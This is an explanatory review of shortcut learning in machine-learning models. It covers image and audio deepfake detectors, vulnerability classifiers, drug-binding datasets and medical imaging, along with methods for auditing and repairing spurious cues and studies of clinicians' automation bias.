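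Compression could cause such false alarms. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) examined neural codecs, networks that compress speech and reconstruct it. Detectors trained on reconstructed speech as an example of fakes learned to associate the codec's traces with fakery. If a phone service used such a codec, a detector might flag a genuine caller.

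### File formats and picture sizes

GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of AI-generated images, combines JPEG photographs with PNG pictures from eight generators. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors rely on this difference in file format. Detectors were more likely to classify a generated picture as real after it was compressed, but this may have been because compression destroyed traces left by the generator.

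The researchers therefore used real photographs, which contain no such traces. They took uncompressed ones from another collection, compressed them, and gave them to a detector trained on pictures from the generator Midjourney.

| Version of the real photographs | Classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

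This is good evidence that the detector treated compression as a sign of a real photograph. Size was also a cue, because each generator produced pictures of one fixed size while the photographs varied. A detector trained on generated pictures of 128 by 128 pixels recognised most real photographs but did worse on those close to that size.

Grommelt and colleagues then trained detectors on real and generated images with the same compression and similar sizes. The table shows the detectors' average accuracy across the eight generators, most of which were absent from the training data.

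| Detector | Original training data | Matched training data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.7% | 82.7% |
| Swin-T | 74.1% | 85.8% |

Accuracy rose even though the matched data contained less than a quarter as many pictures. But it fell by about seven points for some generators whose pictures were the same size as those used in training, which suggests that size had inflated the earlier scores.

The format difference can also make a result impossible to interpret. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a detector had an AUC of 0.996, but the compression settings recorded in each file were enough to separate the real pictures from the generated ones, so the researchers could not tell how much of the score came from traces left by the generator.

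*BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) tests whether a detector treats compression as a cue by measuring how compression changes its estimate of the probability that a picture is generated. A drop in accuracy is not enough to show this, because compression may simply hide useful evidence. If evidence is lost, the estimates for real and generated pictures should move towards each other. If the detector treats compression as a cue, both should move in the same direction.

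They demonstrated this with three detectors, each trained on 800 real and 800 generated pictures.

| Pictures compressed in training | Average change for real pictures | Average change for generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Real only | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Generated only | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors and found that common changes of this type strongly affected several of them. Saving a generated picture as a JPEG might be enough to pass it off as real.

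### Pictures from newer generators

In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well four recent detectors could tell pictures made by GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 from real ones. Half the pictures in each test were real, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Detector | GenImage | GPT Image2 | Nano Banana2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 91.6% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
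| PGC | 98.3% | 57.2% | 72.8% |
| GAPL | 96.7% | 75.1% | 81.1% |
| IAPL | 96.7% | 70.4% | 72.3% |

Zhang and colleagues gave all pictures the same size, compression and file format, so detectors that relied on those cues should do worse. But they also blurred the pictures slightly and included receipts, documents and screenshots, which are rare in older datasets. Those changes could have lowered the detectors' scores too, so the lower scores do not show how much the detectors had relied on shortcuts.

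PGC wrongly flagged 80.6% of the real pictures of subjects such as faces, animals and scenes, so better generators cannot explain all of the errors. As with AI-text detectors, such false alarms can harm honest people. For example, a newspaper might reject a genuine photograph and accuse the photographer of faking it. Detectors can also miss fakes, and an insurer might then pay a claim based on an edited receipt.

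*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports similar difficulties. Ready-made detectors scored between 48.6% and 75.3% on images from GPT-Image-2. One of them, B-Free, scored 72.1% on those images but 98.9% on images from the much older Stable Diffusion 1.3.

### Software vulnerabilities judged out of context

Security teams use models to search software for vulnerabilities, mistakes that an attacker could exploit. False alarms waste programmers' time, and a missed vulnerability may let an attacker in. Many models judge one function (a block of code that does a particular job) at a time.

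But a function's code alone may not show whether it is safe. Suppose a function copies a customer's name into a space for 100 characters. It is safe if the rest of the program checks the name's length first. Otherwise, a longer name could overwrite other data. The function's code is the same in both cases, so a model that reads only the function cannot distinguish them.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examines how models can nevertheless score well on such functions. It found that even a simple classifier got a high score when given only the number of times each word appeared in the code. Word counts do not show what the code does, or even whether a check comes before or after the copying. Vulnerable functions in the dataset may come disproportionately from certain projects, in which case a model could use those projects' typical words as cues.

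This cue-only baseline makes the high scores of more complex models much less impressive. The study also describes work by Rahman and colleagues, who identified misleading variable and function names and stopped their model from using them. Blocking those names could remove a shortcut, but the model would still lack the missing context. Developers could give it the surrounding code or let it abstain.

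In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp and colleagues recommend checking for spurious correlations by looking systematically for factors that could link an irrelevant feature to the label, and by tracing predictions back to individual features. Other disciplines have methods to control for such factors, but these often require information that security researchers lack. For example, a medical researcher may know which hospital a patient attended, but a security researcher may not know who wrote a malicious program.

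### Molecules chosen as non-binders

Drug developers use models to predict which molecules will bind to a protein involved in a disease, so that chemists can test the most promising ones. Training these models requires examples of molecules that bind, called actives, and of molecules that don't. Because laboratories have tested only a small share of the possible combinations of molecules and proteins, datasets often include decoys, molecules that researchers assume do not bind.

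*Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance* explains how the builders of one such dataset chose its decoys. For each active, they ranked candidate molecules by structural similarity to it and discarded the most similar 75%. This was a sensible precaution because a molecule that closely resembles an active may also bind, but it made decoys easy to recognise from their structure. Weight was another cue, since all the molecules above 500 daltons (roughly the mass of 500 hydrogen atoms) were actives.

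A model can therefore predict binding from the molecule alone and ignore the protein. For example, suppose a test contains 100 actives and 5,000 decoys, and the only molecules heavier than 500 daltons are 30 of the actives. A rule that scores these 30 molecules 1 and everything else 0 has an AUC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The score is modest, but chemists usually test only the top-ranked molecules. The rule's top 30 are all actives, whereas 30 randomly chosen molecules would include fewer than one active on average. In a company's own collection, where most heavy molecules do not bind, the rule could waste months of laboratory work and leave better candidates untested. Replacing the protein with an unrelated one would expose the problem, because the ranking would stay the same.

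One fix is to generate decoys whose weight and other simple properties match those of the actives. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* reports that the program DeepCoy could do this without making the decoys much more similar in structure to the actives. On DUD-E, the average similarity was 0.26, against 0.25 for the original decoys. However, if a network generates all the decoys and none of the actives, a model might learn to recognise generated molecules, as an image detector recognises generated pictures.

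### Near-copies in the test data

A model can also score well because the test contains near-copies of its training examples. It can then reuse the answer it learned for the most similar molecule without learning a general rule. *DEEPScreen* describes two common ways to divide data into training and test sets. A random split shows how well a model handles molecules like those it was trained on, while a similarity-based split keeps molecules that closely resemble the training examples out of the test.

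Neither type of split removes the decoy cue, because the builders chose decoys the same way for every active compound. The comparison below shows how to tell the two problems apart in the invented example.

| Change to the test | Model that recalls near-copies | Model that uses weight |
|---|---|---|
| Remove molecules similar to the training data | Score falls | Score stays high |
| Give actives and decoys the same range of weights | Score stays high | Score falls |

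Recall of familiar examples may also affect models that predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 on proteins with mutations. The model tended to predict a structure like the original protein's and missed the deformation that the mutation caused. For mutations with large effects, it did worse than a baseline that used only the ordinary variation between repeated measurements of the same protein.

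A mutated protein can be almost identical to one in the training data, so AlphaFold 3 may be reproducing a structure it was trained on. The study does not establish this, and it examined the shape of the protein, not the position of a drug. Researchers could test drug placement in the same way, by altering the part of the protein where the drug binds until it no longer fits. If the model still put the drug there, it would probably be relying on similar examples from its training data. Such an error would matter most for drug resistance, where a mutation in a virus or tumour stops a drug from binding. Chemists who trusted the prediction could keep developing a drug that no longer works.

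## Which tests reveal shortcuts, and which repairs hold?

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the link between cue and label is weaker at the new source, as it partly was for the COVID-19 detectors. A model that detects chest drains could pass at many hospitals if drains are as closely linked to the label at each one. The other tests miss different shortcuts.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
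|---|---|---|
| External test | Whether accuracy survives a move to new data | Cues that are present everywhere |
| Stratified test | How much skill remains when the cue is constant | Cues that nobody recorded |
| Heatmap | Which parts of an image may have affected the answer | Cues that overlap with the relevant region or fill the image |
| Counterfactual edit | Whether changing the cue changes the answer | Cues that nobody suspected |
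| Dataset audit | Which recorded attributes a model could exploit | Whether a particular model does exploit them |

A counterfactual edit that changes only the cue gives the most direct evidence that a model uses it. Before relying on the model, a hospital also needs to know how well it would do without the cue. A stratified test measures this and the edit does not, so the two work best together. Heatmaps and audits are mainly useful for finding cues to test in this way.

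### Thousands of heatmaps instead of a few

A few sensible heatmaps don't prove that a model avoids shortcuts, because the spurious cue may be missing from those images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, illustrate this with a classifier that distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces. Every photograph had a watermark, which was usually bolder on the smiling ones. Some heatmaps showed that the mouth contributed to the answer, as it should, but in others a bold watermark completely outweighed it.

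Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) compares heatmaps from the whole dataset and groups similar ones. In one demonstration, half of the pictures of the digit zero were red, and the heatmaps formed two clusters, one for pictures the model recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape. SpRAy can also use maps of the network's internal activity, which may separate cues that cover the same part of the picture, such as background texture and a colour cast.

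Combining several detection methods can reduce false alarms. When Cajas and colleagues tested 12 methods on artificial data, seven or more never agreed on a shortcut that wasn't there. But only five detected the weakest shortcut, so a rule requiring seven to agree would miss it.

### Auditing the data before training

The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of a dataset that combines images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics use cameras of different quality, and the cancer clinic's images often contain rulers. A model could learn to associate the camera and the ruler with cancer, and then make mistakes on photos taken with phones.

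Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed G-AUDIT to find such cues before anyone trains a model. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it works:

1. List the attributes recorded for each image, such as the patient's age, the clinic and the year.
2. Measure each attribute's utility, or how much it reveals about the label.
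3. Measure its detectability. To do this, train a network to predict the attribute from the image, and calculate how much its predictions reveal about the true value. Each image goes to a network that did not train on it.
4. Rank the attributes. Those with high utility and high detectability carry the greatest risk.
5. Ask experts whether the high-risk attributes are legitimate evidence.

Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

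I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose each clinic supplies 1,000 images, and 60% of the cancer clinic's lesions and 10% of the general clinic's are malignant. Overall, 35% are malignant, which gives an uncertainty of 0.93 bits. Knowing the clinic lowers this to 0.72 bits on average, so the clinic's utility is 0.21 bits. (G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance and for the number of categories.)

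Besides having utility, the clinic must leave some trace in the image, or a model that receives only the image can't use it. A network might also predict the clinic by recognising cancer, which is more common at one of them, so the researchers train separate networks to predict the clinic from the malignant and benign images. They skip this step when the input influences the label instead of the reverse, because splitting the data by label could then create a false association.

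The table shows their results for the 2019 edition of ISIC, the public collection of skin photographs.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could detect the original height and width even though they received every image at the same size. Drenkow and colleagues think these attributes indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used the same two measures, utility and detectability, to screen medical images. G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In two of three tasks on doctors' notes, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty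 could still treat racial groups differently, since about 95% of the paediatric patients in those data were Black.

To estimate how much harm a cue could do, the researchers added a visible mark to the skin images and varied how closely it followed the label. They tested the trained models on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utility measured for year, height and width, the AUC fell by about 0.2. If the mark and the label each divide the images evenly, a utility of 0.05 means they match only about 63% of the time, so even a weak correlation can do harm. But the test is deliberately extreme, because a real cue is harder to detect and rarely misleads in every case.

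The audit's main weakness is that it ranks only recorded attributes. The skin audit did not include rulers or ink, although The Jerusalem Post mentions a model that produced 40% more false positives on images with clinicians' markings. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would find cues such as chest drains automatically, but someone would first have to record which X-rays show a drain. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not predict malignancy in these data, and a model could still do badly on dark skin if it had few examples to learn from.

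### Balancing the data and protecting the worst-served group

Once developers know the cue, they can break its link to the label in the training data. In the toy example of 1,000 cow and camel photographs, they could use each of the 50 with swapped backgrounds 19 times, so that both animals appeared equally often on grass and sand and the background no longer predicted the label. They could also discard 900 of the photographs with usual backgrounds, but that would leave only 100 for training.

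Worst-group training keeps the data as they are and changes the objective. Instead of the average loss (a measure of error), the best-known method, Group DRO, minimises the largest group loss. It looks for the model parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g, such as cows on sand. In the toy example, this objective favours the shape model, because its error is 6% in every group and the background model's is 100% in two of them.

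### Separating the disease from the confounder

A third type of repair changes the model's internal features. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods on chest X-rays from Stanford. The task was to detect pleural effusion, and the cue was the patient's sex. They selected the training images so that sex matched the label 95% of the time.

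Their network turned each X-ray into four numbers and predicted effusion from the first two and sex from the other two. Training minimised

prediction error + λ × dependence between the two pairs

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the second pair captures the patient's sex and the first pair is independent of it, the effusion prediction cannot rely on sex. The researchers measured dependence in several ways, including distance correlation and mutual information. They also tested adversarial training, which adds a classifier that predicts sex from the features and adjusts the features until that classifier fails.

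The table shows AUCs on the ordinary test images and on images where the link between cue and label was reversed. The eye scans are from a second experiment, in which the models had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) and the cue was an artificial noise pattern.

| Repair | X-rays, ordinary test | X-rays, link reversed | Eye scans, link reversed | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
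| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 min |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 min |

Müller and Berens recommend combining balancing with feature separation. On the X-rays, however, the difference of 0.01 was smaller than the variation between training runs, so balancing alone did just as well. The evidence for the combination comes mainly from the eye scans, where the results for balancing alone also varied a lot. Balancing is simple and fast, so it seems a sensible first choice when the cue is known.

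The distance correlation penalty hardly helped on the X-rays without balancing, probably because sex and effusion almost always went together. Even a perfect sign of effusion then correlates with sex, so the penalty discourages the model from using it unless the data are balanced.

Balancing reduced reliance on the cue without removing it from the features. On the eye scans, a simple classifier could still detect the noise pattern from the drusen features 80% of the time after balancing, compared with 84% without any repair.

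These results come from favourable conditions, with one known cue that was labelled on every image. Müller and Berens warn that a model can switch to another cue when one is blocked. On the eye scans, the repairs also made little difference until the cue matched the label about 90% of the time.

### Missing group labels and rare exceptions

Balancing and worst-group training require developers to know which images contain the cue, and few datasets record this. Delzer and Bender tested five repairs under more realistic conditions, with little data and a very strong correlation that also appeared in the validation data (the images developers use to choose a model's settings). They ran the methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels inferred by SpRAy.

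Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than both Group DRO and retraining the network's last layer on a small balanced set. The comparison may be a little unfair to Group DRO, because the researchers used it to correct models that were already biased, whereas developers normally use it from the start.

The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It makes small changes to an image until the model's answer flips, then adds the edited image to the training data. For example, if changing grass to sand makes the model call a cow a "camel", training on the edited picture with the label "cow" teaches the model not to rely on the background. The method requires no group labels, but someone or something must judge whether the edit changed the animal itself. Bender also helped develop this method, so independent confirmation would be useful.

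SpRAy was a poor substitute for true group labels when the cue was complex or the exceptions were very rare. Rare exceptions also make it hard to choose between repaired models. With 100 validation photographs and the toy example's 95-to-5 mix, only five would have swapped backgrounds, perhaps two cows and three camels. Misclassifying one of those two cows would lower accuracy for that group by 50 percentage points, so the choice of model could depend on chance.

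Developers can also use a model's mistakes to guess which examples are exceptions. A method called Just Train Twice trains one model, assumes that the examples that model gets wrong belong to underrepresented groups, and gives them more weight when training a second model. The approach depends on exceptions being harder to learn than other examples, which is not always true.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested several measures of how difficult an example is to learn. One counts how often a model learns an example and then forgets it. On Waterbirds, a benchmark in which 95% of birds appear on their usual background, ranking images by this measure found the exceptions with an average precision of 23.9%, compared with 4.7% for a random order. On another benchmark, MetaShift, it was barely better than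 random (35.9% compared with 30.4%).

Dharmasiri and colleagues studied how to select a small training subset from a large dataset. Choosing difficult examples sometimes weakened the spurious correlation in the subset, but this did not reliably improve the trained model's accuracy on its worst group. When they trained on smaller and smaller random subsets of Waterbirds, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Developers with little data are therefore more likely to have low worst-group accuracy, and average accuracy will not reveal it.

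### An agent that names the suspicious features

If every training image with the disease also contains the cue, there are no exceptions to copy or give more weight. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, by researchers at the company Goodfire, describes a repair for this case and tests it on chest X-rays, with a chest drain as the cue. The training set contained 576 X-rays with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither.

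The researchers trained a second network to break the output of RAD-DINO, the X-ray foundation model, into 12,288 simpler features. They kept the 120 that best separated patients with and without a pneumothorax. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, then described each feature and rated how likely it was to be a spurious cue, without access to drain labels. It flagged drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

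The flagged features allowed the researchers to sort X-rays into those that probably contained the cues and those that probably did not. The average difference between the two sets of RAD-DINO outputs gives a direction v, along which the output moves when a cue is present. The diagnostic model multiplies the output by a set of weights w, and in the simplest version of the repair, training minimises

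prediction error + λ × (w · v)²

When w · v is zero, a drain can still move RAD-DINO's output along v, but that shift no longer changes the diagnosis. Because drains differ in side and position, the researchers got better results by using several directions at once.

Ordinary training gave 33.3% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, which is still little better than a coin flip, and several versions of the repair matched or exceeded that figure. Each group in the test contained only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points.

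The procedure also still needed some human labels. The agent never received the drain labels, but the researchers used them to choose the repair's settings and to assemble the balanced set of 600 X-rays that were sorted using the agent's features. A hospital without drain labels could not yet repeat the whole procedure.

Penalizing one fixed direction can also fail when training can change the entire network. In tests on Waterbirds, the network learned to encode the background in another direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recalculating the direction every 100 training steps largely solved this, and worst-group accuracy rose from 51.6% to at least 93%. The X-ray experiment avoided the problem because training did not change RAD-DINO.

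### When should a cue stay?

All of these repairs can remove useful evidence. For example, one method in Delzer and Bender's comparison removes the cue's direction from the features of every image. If a real sign of disease lies partly in the same direction, the model loses part of that sign too. A cue that is irrelevant to one diagnosis may also be informative for another.

Whether to keep a cue depends mainly on whether its link to the label will hold where the system is used. In the toy example, the shape model is right 94% of the time everywhere, while the background model is right as often as the animals stand on their usual background. The background model is therefore more accurate only where more than 94% of the animals do so. It is one percentage point better if 95% do but 44 points worse if only 50% do, so developers who are unsure whether the link will hold should probably remove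 the cue.

In the skin clinic example, the same cue can help in one place and mislead in another. Suppose a certain appearance is three times as common among malignant lesions as among benign ones. At the cancer clinic, where 60% of lesions are malignant, a lesion with that appearance has an 82% chance of being malignant. At the general clinic, where 10% are malignant, the chance is 25%. A model that ignored the clinic would give both lesions about 62%, so the camera is useful evidence within these two clinics.

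But if only 1% of the lesions that people photograph with their phones are malignant, the correct probability of malignancy for such a lesion is about 3%. A model that treated a sharp picture as a sign that it came from the cancer clinic would still give 82%. Developers could avoid this by removing the camera cue and giving the model the local cancer rate as a separate number, which each site can update.

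A stable link is not always a sufficient reason to keep a cue, as the chest drain shows.

| Cue | Will its link to the label hold in use? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age, for skin cancer | Usually, because the risk rises with age | Keep it, but check for missed cancers in young patients |
| Camera, for skin cancer | Only while the same clinics see the same kinds of patients | Remove it |
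| Asthma, for death from pneumonia | Only until hospitals use the predictions to decide on care | Remove or correct it |
| Chest drain, for pneumothorax | Usually, but the doctor already knows about the drain | Remove it if the model is meant to find untreated patients |

Developers may be able to keep a cue in some cases and remove it in others. The Goodfire researchers also trained an image classifier to recognise springer spaniels by the tongue when it was visible and by the ears otherwise. A similar rule might let an X-ray model use age for one condition and ignore it for another, but the researchers did not test conditional rules on medical images.

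## Do users and regulators notice when a deployed system relies on a shortcut?

If developers miss a shortcut, the model's users might still catch its mistakes. A doctor can examine the patient and may see that a diagnosis makes no sense. Regulators partly rely on this. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires human oversight of its use. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

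### Clinicians advised by a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this safeguard works. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and looked at their chest X-rays. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible.

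Participants assessed two cases without AI, to measure their own accuracy. Six others included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Another overestimated the likelihood of heart failure in patients with obesity, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

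About half of the participants also received heatmaps whenever a model predicted that a condition was likely. For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density as people get older, rather than the lungs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the baseline of 73.0%.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
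| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Participants got about 62 of every 100 diagnoses right with the biased models and no heatmaps, compared with 73 on their own. The Hospitalist reports that most of this drop was in specificity, meaning that participants more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

Whether the heatmaps helped is less certain. They reduced the loss by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have slightly increased the loss or recovered more than half of it. Even a 7.2-point reduction would leave a loss of about four points. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious, showing the model completely focused on irrelevant areas. A real shortcut could be harder to spot because a chest drain, for example, often overlaps with the lung.

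Many participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could have systematic biases based on patient demographics. The study was an online survey, so clinicians might be more careful or more rushed with real patients.

### Do training, experience and warnings help?

Most later trials planted errors in the AI's advice instead of building a model that relied on a shortcut. They measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny, which matters whatever caused the error.

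Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course that included this training. Those who could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained serious errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The advice was optional, but about 70% of the participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

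Experience helps users somewhat when an AI suggestion is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Users could come to trust a model that relies on a shortcut in the same way, since it is right as long as the cue and the label occur together.

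*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a smaller effect in a simulation with radiology residents. Residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the AI estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell mainly among residents early in their training.

Researchers quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. Hospitals could ask doctors to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation, although this would take up some of the time the AI is supposed to save.

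Another option is to warn doctors about doubtful advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. But the traffic light depends on the three models detecting the error, so it would probably stay green if they had all learned the same shortcut.

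Hiding doubtful predictions has a side effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. Some saw the model's wrong predictions, while others were told that the model had deferred to them.

| Situation | Correct decisions | Needed treatments omitted | Unneeded treatments given |
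|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still omitted more treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one.

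The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A deployed system would have to decide without them, for example by using the model's own confidence. Confidence is a poor guide to shortcut errors, because a model that relies on drains may be very confident that a healthy patient with a drain is ill.

### How often does bad advice overturn a good judgment?

A doctor who agrees with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist was also wrong without AI, so the AI's error replaced a correct diagnosis in only 12.

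Those 12 readings are 10% of the AI's errors, but they are a larger share of the errors on readings that the pathologists could get right by themselves. Despite the AI's error, the pathologists gave a correct diagnosis in 26 readings and a different wrong diagnosis in one. They could therefore have been right without AI in at most 12 + 26 + 1 = 39 of these readings, so the bad advice overturned at least 31% of their correct judgments.

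*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, reports a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as wrong advice overturning a previously correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the consequences worse.

Professionals are sometimes more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI. Final decisions were still less accurate when AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

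*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found that when most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. This is reassuring, but it excludes any cases in which they followed a wrong prediction.

### Would doctors learn from their patients?

A shortcut is harder to recognise than one odd prediction because it may become apparent only across many patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) examined whether physicians learn, from results, that an AI's classification is wrong.

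Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

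| Experiment | Measure | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, 105 physicians | Patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| | Rating (correct answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug, 118 physicians | Patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| | Rating (correct answer: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the labels looked correct because physicians followed them. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of them received the drug. Physicians also left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison.

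This does not explain the second experiment, where treatment made no difference and both groups recovered equally often. The physicians still rated the drug as more effective for patients with the favourable label.

The task was artificial because physicians had no medical history or test results to weigh against the label, and the instructions did not suggest that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. However, the physicians learned each outcome immediately and saw 60 comparable patients in a row, a much better opportunity to learn than most doctors get.

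### Recalls and incident reports

If individual users don't notice a shortcut, a regulator might find it by comparing reports from many hospitals. Nearly all AI medical devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that this route does not require prospective tests on people, so many devices enter use with little or no clinical evaluation. Reports made after a device enters use therefore matter more for finding shortcuts.

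*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that few AI devices had formally left the market. Missing information on clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall. The small number of withdrawals could mean that the devices work well, or that nobody has noticed their faults.

The recorded causes of recalls do not show whether a device relied on a shortcut. The study of early recalls sorted manufacturers' explanations into five categories: diagnostic or measurement errors, delayed or lost function, physical hazards, biochemical hazards, and changes after the device went on sale. A model that detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would presumably count as a diagnostic error, but so would one with a simple programming mistake.

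Some official causes are even less specific. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* reports that the five most common causes account for 86% of AI device recalls. Two of the five are "other" and "under investigation by firm". Without them the figure is 64%, so they cover about 22% of all recalls.

Adverse-event reports have a similar limitation because each usually describes one event, such as a missed pneumothorax. To suspect a shortcut, someone would have to collect many missed cases and notice that none of the patients had a chest drain. The reports would also have to mention that the drain was absent, which their writers would have no reason to do.

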